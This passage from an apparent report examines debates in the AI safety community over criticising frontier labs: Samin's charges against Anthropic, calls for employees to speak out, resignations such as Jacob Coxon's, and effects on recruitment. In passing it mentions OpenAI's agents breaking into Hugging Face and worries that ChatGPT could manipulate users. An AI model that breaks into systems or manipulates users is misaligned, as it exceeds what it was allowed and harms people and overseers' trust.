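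People inside a lab can also use outside criticism. An employee who thinks a decision is wrong may not change it by saying so, but can warn a manager that it will look bad. A former member of DeepMind's communications and policy staff, who joined in 2018, described in a comment on Ngo's essay how much the company cared about its public image. Staff wanted either good publicity or none, and they coached researchers who were asked about extinction risk to dismiss it as science-fiction alarmism and steer the conversation towards health or climate. Changing that guidance took months of internal lobbying. Things kept improving as the subject became more respectable outside the company, and eventually supporting safety work raised a person's status.

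This account supports both public and private pressure, because employees did the lobbying and a change in public opinion made further progress easier. The account also shows how criticism could backfire, because a company that fears controversy may restrict what its researchers say.

Marks doubts that pressure matters much at Anthropic. In his experience, its leaders have been reasonable when safety staff ask for things, and he thinks better evidence of danger would achieve more than pushing harder. He concedes that if the leaders have fooled him, they could probably fool a newcomer too. His view is useful because he sees these decisions being made, but he also works for the people he is judging. Evidence and criticism can also work together, since a documented complaint about a broken commitment supplies both evidence and pressure.

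Finally, critics hope that criticism will act as a deterrent. A lab that was harmed by the criticism after it broke one promise may think harder before breaking another. This only works if the lab can avoid criticism by behaving well, since its leaders gain nothing by keeping their word if critics will condemn the company anyway.

A lab can also escape criticism by making vaguer promises, or by changing them. One Anthropic employee has listed conditions under which he would quit, including a severe or wilful violation of the company's safety framework. The framework is its published policy on which dangerous capabilities trigger which precautions. Another forum member asked him what could count as a violation if Anthropic could rewrite the framework once it became too burdensome. The employee had shared only a sample of his conditions, so outsiders can't fully check whether he keeps to them.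 Ngo wants people in such positions to publish the beliefs their decisions depend on, and then to admit when events disprove those beliefs or say when they have changed their minds.

### Why critics hold back

A forum writer argued in 2024 that the AI safety community may produce too little criticism of the labs, comparing it to a public good that benefits everyone but burdens only the person who provides it. Many people entering AI safety hoped to work at a lab one day and expected that a reputation for attacking labs would end their chances. The labs and Open Philanthropy also controlled much of the field's money. Groups that openly criticised labs risked being called untrustworthy or unserious, and the writer suspected that people exaggerated real doubts about those groups because of their criticism.

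The writer found it easier to judge the labs after spending time in London and Washington, among people with fewer ties to them. This is one person's experience, and the writer admitted that moving the other way might have had the opposite effect.

The person who ran AI Lab Watch, a website that graded the labs' safety practices, disputed parts of the argument, saying that senior people in AI safety had been overwhelmingly positive about the site and that some of the complaints about the more combative groups were fair. But they agreed that people often avoid criticising labs because they fear the consequences for themselves, their organisation or their associates. The original writer replied that a detailed scorecard threatens a lab's interests much less than a challenge to its whole safety strategy. Both could be right, because people who welcome a scorecard might respond differently to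 someone who called for a lab to stop.

People who withhold criticism to look moderate can also make those who speak out look more extreme. In a 2023 forum post, Connor Leahy and Gabe, who wanted all work towards AGI to stop, said that many safety people agreed with them in private but publicly endorsed only the labs' own scaling policies, sometimes to keep their ties with the labs. As a result, when the two argued for a halt, others told them that most of the safety community disagreed.

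Leahy and Gabe called this lying, and their post ended with a score of minus five. One commenter replied that someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 can honestly campaign for $15 because it has a better chance of passing. Another suggested that many people didn't call for a halt because they didn't want one. The post relied on conversations with unnamed people, so readers couldn't tell how many had hidden their views. The first commenter is right about honesty, but when people who want $20 campaign for $15, anyone who openly asks for $20 appears to have less support than they do.

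### Whether outsiders get a hearing

Ngo would like more people to refuse jobs at labs that behave badly, and to speak freely because they don't depend on those labs. Ngo praises Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and then warned the public about it, as an example of integrity. But Jan Kulveit, of the Alignment of Complex Systems group in Prague, argued in the comments on *What just happened?* that people listened to Kokotajlo partly because he had worked at OpenAI. If Kokotajlo had been more principled, Kulveit said, he would never have joined, and few people would have noticed what he said. Kulveit added that the same was partly true of Ngo.

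At a retreat in early 2023, Kulveit's own group discussed ways to get more out of language models, such as giving them room to write out their thinking, but published none of it because it would have made AI more powerful. Kulveit wrote that nobody gives credit for holding back. The group then had trouble keeping staff and raising money, although its funding has improved since 2026. He doubted that most people could keep making such sacrifices, and thought that more often they gradually come to believe that whatever pays well is also good for the world.

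Ngo accepted much of this. He said the money and prestige he got from OpenAI should make readers more sceptical of his advice, and that Hoffman had made the right criticisms early but the wider community had hardly noticed him. But he didn't recommend joining a lab to gain a platform, because he thought most safety researchers at OpenAI had become worse at dealing with deception and power struggles while they were there. He would rather have a small group that rewards people for turning down such jobs.

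Others in the discussion disagreed about how much standing a lab job gives someone. One said that in his circle, having worked at a lab, especially on making AI more powerful, was a serious mark against a person. Another named Yudkowsky and Soares among those who had won plenty of attention without working at a lab. A third answered that attention isn't the same as authority, and that the public wants to hear from recognised AI experts, most of whom work at labs, universities or start-ups. Kulveit's point is therefore strongest for critics who want to persuade people outside the safety community. It applies less to a critic who can prove a specific charge with documents, because readers can check the documents no matter who supplies them.

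### When critics are wrong

Critics make mistakes, and a false accusation can spread as widely as a true one. Ngo cited the release of a paper on scaling laws, which showed how language models improve with size, as proof that Amodei wouldn't hold back research that sped up AI. After seeing more evidence, he added a note to his essay retracting the claim. Readers could see the correction because both the claim and the retraction were public. A private rumour would have been much harder to correct, but would also have reached fewer people.

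Marks's larger objection is that Ngo counts the harm that safety researchers did at the labs without properly counting the good. Today's AI systems could cause a lot of havoc but mostly don't. They also write out something close to their reasoning in ordinary language, which people can monitor. Marks thinks this is partly due to safety work, while Ngo attributes it mostly to luck. If Marks is right, criticism that drove researchers out of the labs could have left the world worse off, even if every factual charge in it was true.

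Ngo responds that people should stop relying on such calculations. When people defend their work with claims about what would have happened without it, he wants the community to assume that they are rationalising, unless they have shown integrity through some personal sacrifice, such as by publicly opposing their employer. A commenter objected that this would demand too much conformity and rule out many useful plans, since everybody has to guess at the effects of their choices. Critics have to guess too, so by Ngo's standard anyone who claims that more open criticism would have made OpenAI or Anthropic behave better should face the same suspicion.

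## The view that form and speaker decide the effect

Scott Alexander feared an all-out campaign against the labs, while Richard Ngo wants people to talk honestly in public about particular failures. Both could be right. Some members of the safety community take a middle view, that certain kinds of criticism reduce cooperation very little and others reduce it a lot. They think the effect depends less on the amount of criticism than on how it is made and who makes it.

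If this view is right, critics can hold labs accountable with little harm to cooperation with safety staff. But people who find the view appealing disagree about which criticism does little harm. They argued about this at length twice on LessWrong in late 2025, once over an attack on Anthropic and once over whether lab employees should speak out.

### Samin's case against Anthropic

Mikhail Samin runs two small nonprofits that work on AI governance and safety. On 28 November 2025 he published a long post arguing that nobody should trust Anthropic unless it changed its governance. He asked people considering non-safety jobs there to weigh his evidence, and existing staff to think seriously about giving up work on making AI more capable or to press for stronger governance. The post covers most of the scale of criticism, from complaints about single acts to a charge about the leaders' character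 and an appeal to their employees' consciences.

Readers can check some of Samin's charges against public documents. In October 2023 Anthropic promised in its safety framework to plan for a pause in training and to manage its finances so that it could afford one. Later versions dropped the promise, and he says Anthropic never announced the removal or listed it among the changes. Anthropic had also promised to define the tests for each danger level before training models at the level below. It removed that promise in October 2024 and acknowledged the removal only in a later list of changes, which attributed it to the wrong version.

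Samin also accuses Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, of lying about New York's RAISE Act, an AI safety bill. Clark had warned that the bill could bring multi-million-dollar fines for minor violations and was a real risk to smaller companies. Samin points out that it covered only models that took more than $100 million of computing to train.

Samin bases other charges on sources he doesn't name. He reports that Nishad Singh, a former FTX executive and early investor in Anthropic, shared Dustin Moskovitz's impression that the company wouldn't push the frontier of AI capabilities. He also says that in December 2024 Clark urged Congressman Jay Obernolte to support a federal override of state AI laws. One commenter said nobody could judge this without more context, since Obernolte might already have been planning such a law.

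In places, Samin also makes claims about why Anthropic acted as it did. He writes that Anthropic tried to weaken and then kill SB 1047, a California safety bill, and that it did better than its rivals only because its own staff pushed back. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who works on alignment at Anthropic, denied that the company had tried to kill the bill or that staff pressure explained its conduct. He said Anthropic had proposed turning a strong bill that couldn't become law into a weaker one that could.

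Ngo criticized the post, although he agreed that Anthropic had done various shady things and that someone should collect them in one place. He complained that "untrustworthy" gave readers nothing to measure, because Samin hadn't said whether he meant less trustworthy than other labs, than companies in general or than most people. Ngo thought a good critic should state a standard of behaviour and show where a company fell short of it. He would have preferred a few solidly proven charges, kept separate from Samin's conclusions. Criticisms like Samin's, he wrote, mostly create "a miasma of distrust between Anthropic and LessWrong" without establishing which clear standards Anthropic has broken.

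When Samin asked for examples, Ngo listed six statements. One was that Clark "would have known" his claim about small companies was false. Another was that Anthropic had become basically just as focused on selling products as OpenAI. Ngo said that the two companies might differ greatly in how much staff, computing power or executives' time they put into products, and that he couldn't tell whether Samin knew anything about this.

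Ngo is right about those statements but too harsh on the post as a whole. Its criticism that Anthropic's promise to plan for a pause disappeared is close to what he asked for, because Anthropic set that standard itself and anyone can compare the documents.

Samin also had a reason for listing so many charges. He expected Anthropic's employees to have an explanation for each incident, so he wanted them to consider the incidents together and ask what kind of company would produce them. He argued that if the leaders had changed their minds only because they were learning, some of the changes should have made Anthropic more responsible, but they consistently made it less so. This argument is reasonable if he collected the incidents fairly, but if he picked only changes that loosened Anthropic's rules, his selection would explain the pattern.

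A reader called Lucie, who had discussed the draft with Samin for hours, rewrote the argument in a milder form. She said that Anthropic's leaders most likely had an explanation for every incident, and that employees should keep two possibilities in mind: the company was still pursuing its mission, or its leaders had stopped doing so reliably and were good at persuading their staff otherwise. Another commenter, who found it extremely implausible that the leaders were conspiring to deceive employees, liked the spirit of her version a lot more than the original, but Samin said she had misrepresented his views.

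Ngo also judged the post partly by its author. He thought Samin had relied on weak evidence in two earlier attacks, one on the head of the organisation that runs LessWrong and one on a biology start-up funded by OpenAI. He disclosed that he was friends with the people Samin had attacked, and that about two-thirds of his wealth was in OpenAI shares. Samin replied that he had written the earlier pieces quickly and held this one to the standards of journalism. When a commenter pointed out that a quotation attributed to an unnamed Anthropic employee was another forum member's recollection of a conversation, Samin publicly corrected the post, deleting the quotation and apologising. Still, Ngo's reaction suggests that a critic who seems careless once will have more trouble getting people to consider a better-documented complaint later.

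Ngo's "miasma" claim is about lost cooperation, but he gave no example of anything Anthropic had stopped doing. Hatfield-Dodds's comments are better evidence of harm. He wrote that he was "so very tired of these threads", and in another discussion he said a loud minority made the community around AI safety by far the most hostile place he spent time in. He understood why many of his colleagues might stay away, but he keeps taking part because he occasionally learns something useful. If people like him give up, critics lose readers who could tell them which of their accusations are wrong.

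### How much proof a critic owes

Gabriel Alfour met a similar complaint when he wrote *How to think about enemies*, a post about the environmental group Greenpeace. He argued that people who support nuclear power should recognise Greenpeace as an enemy. In his account, Greenpeace lobbies politicians against nuclear power and carbon offsets and uses its influence with hundreds of other organisations to fight them, which goes further than thinking there are better answers to climate change.

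One reader downvoted the post for not backing up its claims. The reader said that anyone who publishes something that will make people think worse of a real person or organisation should cite sources as a journalist would. Alfour called this a selective demand for rigour. He argued that if people need evidence to criticise an organisation but not to praise it, a forum's members will end up thinking too highly of everyone.

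The reader answered that practically every group that argues about politics criticises its opponents too carelessly. High standards needn't make criticism milder. The reader would have accepted a post that attacked Greenpeace twice as much if Alfour had substantiated it, and guessed that stricter standards make a community's criticism more effective.

Alfour then said that LessWrong's members had repeatedly helped DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic while having bad feelings about them, and that treating the labs as enemies would have prevented this mistake. The reader cited the answers to Adam Shimi's 2020 question to show that the forum was never enthusiastic about OpenAI, but Alfour noted that the most popular answer recommended considering a job there. He said that someone who saw the company as an opponent would have expected it to use all its research, including Paul Christiano's safety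 research, to build more powerful AI.

The word "enemy" makes Alfour sound fiercer than he is, since he also wants people to stay cordial and professional with their enemies. The comparison with Greenpeace is imperfect because supporters of nuclear power don't usually work for Greenpeace or need anything from it, whereas many safety researchers work for the labs and others need the labs' models for their research.

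The reader's standard favours whoever holds the records. Outsiders rarely see a lab's internal documents, and employees who describe them may risk their jobs. Samin left some information out of his post because it could have identified a source. A forum that accepted only fully documented charges would exclude some true ones. Ngo admitted that his standard made criticism harder, and that the community had historically been too ready to trust labs. Critics could meet much of his complaint, without saying any less, by marking which statements they can document and which are hearsay or guesses.

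### Whether lab employees should speak out

People who work at a lab know more about it than outside critics do, and they have more to lose by criticising it. In September 2025 Mateusz Bagiński and Samuel Buteau asked employees who privately thought the race to build superintelligence was unacceptably dangerous to say so publicly, and to say they would prefer a ban. They also asked employees with influence to press their lab to let staff speak without retaliation, and to tell the public if it refused. They said the rest of the community should praise people who joined a lab and spoke out, and be deeply sceptical about the motives of people who joined and kept quiet.

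Bagiński and Buteau didn't ask anyone to resign. In their view, an employee could tell colleagues that if some lab had to win, it should be theirs, and still support a rule that would stop every lab at once. They considered supporting such a rule more loyal than asking one's own company to accept a burden that its rivals would escape. They also thought that a statement involving some personal sacrifice would help outsiders tell employees who had joined to reduce the danger from those who had joined for the salary.

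Their main argument was that people can't coordinate a halt unless they know how many others want one. An Anthropic employee who works on making AI more capable wrote in reply that a global moratorium lasting decades would be a substantial improvement on the present course. The employee would probably quit if large fractions of people at other labs felt the same and would act on it, but didn't believe they would. The employee also said that expressing such views inside Anthropic carried little social penalty, though this might not be true at other labs.

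Neel Nanda, who works on safety at Google DeepMind, declined to make such a statement. He didn't think a ban was politically feasible, and he didn't think alignment was so hard that every other plan must fail. He also said that even if he agreed with the statement, publishing it would probably do no good, because either nobody would notice it or it could annoy colleagues and reduce his influence inside the lab.

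Nanda didn't expect a lab to fire anyone for this, since that would create a martyr. He worried that senior people would start to see safety researchers in general as radical troublemakers and become harder to influence, so one researcher's statement could make the others less effective too. When another commenter asked how likely this was, he said it had surely happened to some extent already. By then OpenAI had lost safety staff in about three waves and gone through what many saw as an attempted coup, and he was sure leaders at other labs had noticed.

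Nanda was also concerned about interviews. He said large companies let employees talk to journalists or appear on podcasts on the understanding that they won't cause trouble, and that press offices often require the right to edit a podcast. An employee who caused trouble would probably lose permission to do more interviews. He thought people who wanted to change a lab's culture would do better to write an internal memo and get colleagues talking about it.

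Nate Soares, who gave the fullest reply, thought politicians were confused about whether the danger was real, partly because people at the labs never said that the world would be better off without the race. He said several elected officials had made similar remarks to him. A lab that admits there is a lot of risk sounds very different from one that begs the world to shut down every lab, including itself. Soares guessed that even twelve respected people taking this position at one lab could make it more acceptable there, and perhaps eventually allow the lab's leaders to take it too.

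Soares agreed that a little-known researcher might achieve more by arguing inside the company. But he thought a researcher who talked cheerfully about alignment on podcasts, and never mentioned that the situation was crazy, gave listeners the false impression that scientists had it under control. If a lab withdrew someone's permission to give interviews for saying so in passing, he said, that person had probably overestimated how much good they could do there and should consider working elsewhere. Nanda thought Soares was reading too much into the habits of a press office. The staff who approve interviews don't decide which safety techniques a lab uses, so a researcher who couldn't persuade the press office might still influence that choice.

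A commenter who had worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind used to agree with Nanda but now agreed with Soares. At OpenAI, the commenter had been vaguely afraid of speaking publicly, even when they hardly cared whether they stayed or left. In hindsight, they thought they had often had nothing concrete to fear. This is one person's memory, but it suggests that employees may overestimate how much speaking out would harm them.

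Nanda also doubted that a few more people speaking out would matter when scientists as eminent as Geoffrey Hinton already had. He said he would be "pretty shocked" if more than 50 lab employees, out of thousands, were willing to ask for a shutdown of every lab. The employees' open letter after the Hugging Face break-in drew far more signatures than that, but it asked for a slowdown, which is a milder request. Signing with a thousand others is also safer than speaking alone, because a manager can't easily sideline them all.

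Others in the discussion worried about what would happen if the community came to expect such statements. One predicted that employees would face pressure to say more extreme things than they believed. Politicians then couldn't tell which statements were sincere, so the statements would be worth less as evidence. Another, who had signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause but now thought it premature, feared that early calls for a pause could use up political support needed later, when there was better evidence of danger.

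### Weighing the gains against the losses

A simple inequality makes these disagreements easier to compare. It is only an illustration, and nobody in the arguments proposed it. Criticism pays when

pG + s > dC

Here p is the added chance that the lab changes its conduct because of the criticism, and G is the value of that change. C is the value of cooperation between the lab and the safety community, and d is the share of it that the criticism destroys. The term s is the bargaining power that safety staff inside the lab gain from the criticism, negative if they lose some.

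Suppose a criticism adds a 10 percent chance of a change worth 10 points, the cooperation is worth 20 points, and safety staff's bargaining power stays the same. The expected benefit is 0.1 × 10, or 1 point. If the criticism destroys 2 percent of the cooperation, the loss is 0.02 × 20, or 0.4 points, for a net gain of 0.6. If it destroys 8 percent, the loss is 1.6 points, for a net loss of 0.6. The benefit and the loss are equal at 5 percent.

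The difference between 2 and 8 percent would be hard to observe. A lab with 100 safety researchers might have two or eight fewer a year later for many reasons unrelated to its critics. People can therefore watch the same events and disagree about whether a criticism was worth making, even if they agree about everything else.

A change in insiders' bargaining power could also reverse the result. Soares hopes public statements would strengthen safety staff, and a gain in bargaining power of more than 0.6 points would make even the more damaging criticism worthwhile. Nanda fears they would weaken staff, and a loss of more than 0.6 points would make the less damaging criticism harmful. Ngo's objection to Samin concerns d and p. He thinks vague accusations damage relations with a lab without giving it a clear breach to answer for.

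The view that careful criticism does little damage assumes that a critic can reduce d, the harm to the relationship, without also reducing p, the chance that the criticism works. But a lab might change its conduct only when criticism hurts, in which case a complaint too gentle to damage the relationship may also be too gentle to work. The inequality also adds up everyone's gains and losses, so it can't predict whether a critic who bears most of the losses will speak.

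Evidence can narrow some of these numbers. To estimate d, researchers can look at whether criticism deters safety-minded people from working at the labs, and whether labs stop cooperating with their critics. Campaigns that made specific demands offer the best evidence about p. Calls to stop AI development bear mostly on s, through the radical flank effect, in which a movement's harsher wing strengthens or weakens its moderates.

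G and C are much harder to measure because they depend on how dangerous someone thinks AI is and how much good they think the labs do. In the argument over Samin's post, an OpenAI employee was glad that Anthropic existed and called many criticisms of both companies unrealistic. Another commenter suspected that the employee thought a catastrophe was much less likely than the critics did. At the other extreme, C is negative if the cooperation has done more to speed up a dangerous race than to make AI safer.

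## Does criticism turn safety-minded people away from the labs?

Criticism could drive recruits away from the labs in two ways. Someone who already worries about AI risk might read that working at OpenAI is wrong and take a job elsewhere, which may help other employers of safety researchers. Or an AI researcher with no strong views might hear a safety advocate insult a colleague and turn against safety work itself, which is what Scott Alexander feared when he compared AI researchers to Texas oilmen. This second effect would make hiring harder for every employer of safety researchers.

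A lab could use its own hiring records to check whether criticism deters applicants. It could compare how many people applied for safety jobs before and after a widely read criticism, how many turned down offers, and what reasons they gave. It would also need to compare the results with those of a lab that had not been criticized, because applications also depend on pay and other available jobs.

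An experiment could test whether criticism turns AI researchers in general away from safety work. Hiring records can't show this, since most researchers never apply. Researchers chosen at random would read either an article condemning lab employees or one on an unrelated subject, then say whether they would consider safety work. The sample would have to be large. AI Impacts, which surveys AI researchers, got 1,714 answers when it asked when human-level AI would arrive, according to *Big Picture AI Safety*, a set of interviews from the nonprofit FAR.AI. If an experiment of that size gave each article to half the sample, and about half of all researchers were open to safety work to begin with, it would probably detect a drop of seven percentage points but would usually miss a drop of three.

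People who argue about lab jobs don't cite any data of this kind. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), a guide from the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, draws on three surveys of people it considers experts. But they were asked for opinions about lab jobs, and the guide gives no figures on hiring or retention and cites no study of how criticism affects applicants. The forum writers who disagree with the guide don't offer such data either. Both sides rely on interviews, individual career decisions and resignation letters.

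### What 17 safety experts said

In the FAR.AI interviews, held between March 2023 and February 2024, the interviewer asked 17 AI safety experts about the future of AI, what to do about it, and whether the safety community had made any big mistakes. There was no consensus. Commonly cited mistakes included putting people off with weird or extreme views, which is close to Alexander's worry, and fuelling a race between the leading AI companies by supporting them, which is close to Richard Ngo's. Some participants thought it had been a mistake to campaign for a pause in AI development. Others said the community was too insular, relied too much on theory or had ignored government policy for too long.

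These answers show that both complaints were common among experts before the 2024 departures from OpenAI. They can't show how many people the extreme views put off, because everyone in the sample took the risk of an existential catastrophe at least somewhat seriously, and so the sample left out anyone the community had driven away. Nobody from Eliezer Yudkowsky's institute was available, although many participants criticised it. Holding an extreme view about AI is also different from criticising a lab, since someone could find talk of extinction absurd and still agree that OpenAI had broken a promise.

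### How career advice has changed

80,000 Hours has become warier of the labs. An earlier version of its guide *Should you work at a leading AI lab?* said that many roles had a high potential to reduce risk, and counted the chance to shape a lab's approach to governance as an advantage. The August 2024 version changes this to "some" roles, and warns that hoping to influence a company's culture probably shouldn't be a big reason to join.

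Koehler (2024), in *Should you work at a frontier AI company?*, announced the new version and said that events over the previous year had made the charity more concerned. The guide cites Altman's firing and return, OpenAI's attempt to end its nonprofit's direct control, and the resignations of senior safety staff. All of this concerns the company's conduct, which applicants can only take into account if somebody tells them about it. OpenAI used financial pressure to get departing employees to sign non-disparagement agreements, and the guide says it stopped only after a public outcry in 2024. The guide also refers readers to AI Lab Watch's safety grades.

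A documented complaint can reach job applicants through an adviser they trust, even if the critic never addresses them. An applicant who then stays away would correctly say that the lab's behaviour put them off. When a criticism is accurate, its effect on recruitment is very hard to separate from that of the conduct it describes. It makes more sense to blame the critic for a lost recruit when the criticism is false or exaggerated.

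Criticism can also move people from one lab to another. Anthropic had AI Lab Watch's highest score when 80,000 Hours updated its guide. TVN24's *Głęboko wierzymy, że AI może zabić wszystkich ludzi* reports that the researcher Jacob Coxon left OpenAI for Anthropic in 2026 because of its reputation for taking safety more seriously. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) announced that he was leaving the safety community's largest funder to help design the character of Anthropic's AI model, Claude. These two cases don't show how many other people stayed away, but a critic's ratings may help a lab that compares well with its rivals to recruit.

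The guide still doesn't tell people to avoid the labs. It says "it's complicated" and that a lab job may be the best option for some readers, but it advises against most roles outside safety, governance and security unless they trust the company's leaders. 80,000 Hours has ties to Anthropic. The guide discloses that Holden Karnofsky co-founded the charity's largest funder and that his wife, Daniela Amodei, owns shares in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

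*Several promising software engineers have asked me*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, is much blunter. Its author tells engineers who ask about working at a frontier lab that the answer is always "No", because the labs mainly produce research that brings dangerous machines closer. Engineers who ask for such advice probably have doubts already, so even if every one of them turned down a lab, the advice wouldn't account for all of those decisions.

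### The reasons people give for leaving

People who resign publicly usually give their reasons. In spring 2024, several senior members of OpenAI's superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems much smarter than people, left the company. According to 80,000 Hours, they complained of a lack of support, and OpenAI had reportedly not given them the 20 percent of its computing power it had publicly promised for their work. OpenAI then dissolved the team.

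Two more researchers left in February 2026. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research, wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, but gave no specific reason for leaving, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over its advertising plans and the possibility that ChatGPT would manipulate users.

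Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 got far more attention. He was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a large amount of data. He wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* reports that he thought many people at OpenAI hadn't absorbed what was at stake. He thought Anthropic's staff had absorbed it, but believed that nobody else would act responsibly and so they had to get there first.

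Coxon had little to gain from leaving when he did. Anthropic's employees must stay six months before they own any of their shares, and he left after four, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. He said he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors. He objected to the race between AI companies, and feared that the pressure to win would lead them to cut corners.

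None of these people is reported to have blamed outside criticism, which is weak evidence that it isn't a major cause of departures. Someone worn down by hostile strangers might prefer to give a more dignified reason, and people who leave quietly or never apply don't publish letters. When Coxon left, Anthropic lost a worried employee but not a safety researcher, since he had helped make its models more capable.

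In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel says he thinks outside ideas mattered more than Coxon let on. He claims that Coxon belonged to the safety community before he worked at either lab and resigned with help from its media operation. The post is hostile, and Goertzel calls it quickly assembled. Even if he is right about Coxon's past, it doesn't show that criticism keeps people out, because Coxon would have known the case against the labs and worked at two of them for three years anyway.

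Coxon's former colleagues didn't treat his criticism as an attack on them. The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) reports that one Anthropic employee wrote in a group chat, "It's what we've all been saying." The article draws on a dozen employees at several AI companies, six of whom said that some staff were now urging top executives to pause. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon. He put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent, and said that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence.

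Here a harsh public charge seems to have brought worried employees together and made them more willing to speak. But they already had reasons to be alarmed. Nine of the people in the newspaper's account described employees meeting after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, well before Coxon spoke up. Coxon was also one of them and had given up money to speak, so a stranger who wrote the same words might have been received less well.

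### Whether to resign or refuse

Around the time Coxon left, Kabir (2026), a LessWrong member, urged lab employees not to do the same. *Dear God, Please Do Not Resign In Protest* advised them to refuse harmful work and make the lab fire them. If they thought the whole company was on a bad course, they could refuse to do any work until, for example, it stopped its training runs.

Kabir expected a firing to make bigger headlines than a resignation. Lab leaders present themselves as thoughtful and sincere, which is why many talented people work for them. If they fired a respected colleague for objecting on moral grounds, other employees would trust them less, so the leaders would be more likely to negotiate. Resigning lets the lab fill the job with someone less willing to object. Refusing to work also puts the employee's career at risk for longer than resigning does, which gives outsiders more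 reason to believe the employee is sincere.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thought the labs probably wouldn't fire anyone for objecting. They could afford to give the objector a job with no real work and wait for a mistake that made a firing look reasonable. Someone who resigns can at least choose when to leave. Coxon's case supports Habryka's view, because the *Wall Street Journal* covered the resignation of an ordinary engineer. Another commenter pointed out that such an article takes preparation and Coxon must have found an interested journalist first.

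Staying at a lab but refusing some work is especially awkward for safety staff. A lab rarely asks them to do anything that would look unethical in a headline, so objecting to the company's general direction could look like refusing to do their own job. Outsiders also have trouble checking whether someone is really refusing. One commenter wrote that everyone can see a resignation, but an employee who stays, refuses some tasks and argues with colleagues could easily be making excuses for keeping a large salary. However, an OpenAI employee said they had joined with a commitment not to work on anything harmful, including making AI more capable. The employee had a relaxed first manager and an established reputation, and called the experience unusual.

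*What the pro-democracy movement knows about quitting*, by a campaigner for democracy in the United States, takes up Kabir's idea. It uses research by Pinckney and Trilling on elected governments that were eroding democratic institutions, and on officials and others who turned against those governments. Refusing to cooperate succeeded 67 percent of the time, and verbal protest 33 percent. Institutions moved towards democracy about 39 percent of the time when campaigners relied mainly on quiet outreach to people inside them. Campaigns that relied on public pressure did worse than no campaign at all.

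Those results would favour quiet persuasion over public criticism if they applied to AI labs, but there are good reasons to doubt that they do. The sample was small and the figures show only correlations. Campaigners may turn to public pressure after an institution has refused to listen, which would make pressure look worse than it is. A commenter also doubted that lessons from people who face violence or coercion apply to lab employees. The author replied that most people in the data had risked their careers and friendships, much as lab employees do.

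Some suggestions went beyond open refusal. One of Kabir's readers proposed quietly undermining harmful projects, and paulb suggested on the Effective Altruism Forum that worried employees slow progress in ways that weren't obvious. If lab managers came to expect this, they would have a reason to avoid hiring anyone from the safety community. Open criticism gives them much less reason, because managers can see what an open critic is doing.

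### Whether the lost recruits matter

Remmelt Ellen, who wants to restrict the labs, would be glad if fewer safety researchers joined them, and gives four reasons in *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research* (2024). Safety researchers can't keep up with engineers who keep making the models larger and connecting them to more of the world. Their discoveries also help the labs build better products, and research on dangerous capabilities may give colleagues ideas. Managers under commercial pressure can move safety staff to other work. And a safety team makes a lab look responsible, which helps it recruit idealists, lobby politicians and win customers.

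Ellen calls this last effect safety-washing. It reverses the usual worry about recruitment, because the more talented and sincere the safety researchers are, the better they make the lab look. Ellen would rather see "less talented sketchy-looking people" take the jobs. Ellen argues that if 80,000 Hours and similar groups stopped recommending the labs, a whole community would realise that it might need to restrict the labs' work.

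Benjamin, of 80,000 Hours, replied that the charity disagreed and thought working at a lab, even outside safety, could be the best step for some readers. Ellen answered that people could click on a vacancy without reading the charity's warnings, and suggested linking to the warnings beside each lab job. About nine months earlier, Ellen had also complained to the charity privately. 80,000 Hours had removed one of the listings, for a software engineer, but still advertised jobs such as prompt engineer and IT support.

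Another commenter argued that refusing a lab job changes little, because the lab will hire someone slightly less skilled and less worried about safety. The safety-washing would continue, and the lab would have one fewer person telling colleagues to be careful. This commenter would encourage worried people to take jobs making AI more capable, because they might see more of what the lab was doing, and colleagues would find it harder to dismiss an engineer's fears than those of someone who works on safety. The reaction to Coxon, a pretraining researcher, fits that prediction.

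80,000 Hours itself doesn't think replacements cancel out a person's effect. Its guide says that a job offer is a sign you would do the work better than the next candidate, and that high salaries and fast hiring suggest the labs are short of talent. So a lab does worse safety research when a good safety researcher stays away, while the absence of a good engineer slows the lab down a little.

Suppose a lab has 1,000 researchers, 100 of whom worry about catastrophe, and critics persuade half of the worried ones to leave. If the lab replaces them with people who don't worry, it works about as fast as before with half as many worried staff. If it can't replace anyone, it loses 5 percent of its researchers, and the worried share still falls from 10 percent to about 5. Ellen would welcome the slower work and the lab's loss of the respectability that worried staff give it. The commenter would be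 more concerned about having 50 fewer people there to speak up about the risk.

Who is right depends on what safety staff achieve inside the labs. Ellen had heard third-hand that Google was making DeepMind's safety researchers spend some of their time on its Gemini models, but couldn't confirm it. 80,000 Hours has heard of companies encouraging people who applied for risk-reduction jobs to try for other roles, and OpenAI's treatment of its superalignment team also fits Ellen's argument. The best evidence on the other side is Anthropic's 2023 safety framework, which seems to have influenced OpenAI and DeepMind to write their own. These examples don't show what a typical safety researcher accomplishes.

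Ellen also complained that nobody at a lab had yet blown the whistle. Commenters replied that there was nothing to reveal, since everyone knew the labs were trying to build AGI. Since then, Daniel Kokotajlo has given up a lot of money by refusing to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement, and Coxon has described what his colleagues said in private. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that public attention to AI risk surged after Coxon's post, helped by lab chief executives' calls for a slowdown. Coxon's example weakens the case for keeping worried people out of the labs altogether, because he could report those conversations only by having worked there. It gives less support to staying, since both he and Kokotajlo spoke out by leaving.

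## Do labs withdraw cooperation from their critics?

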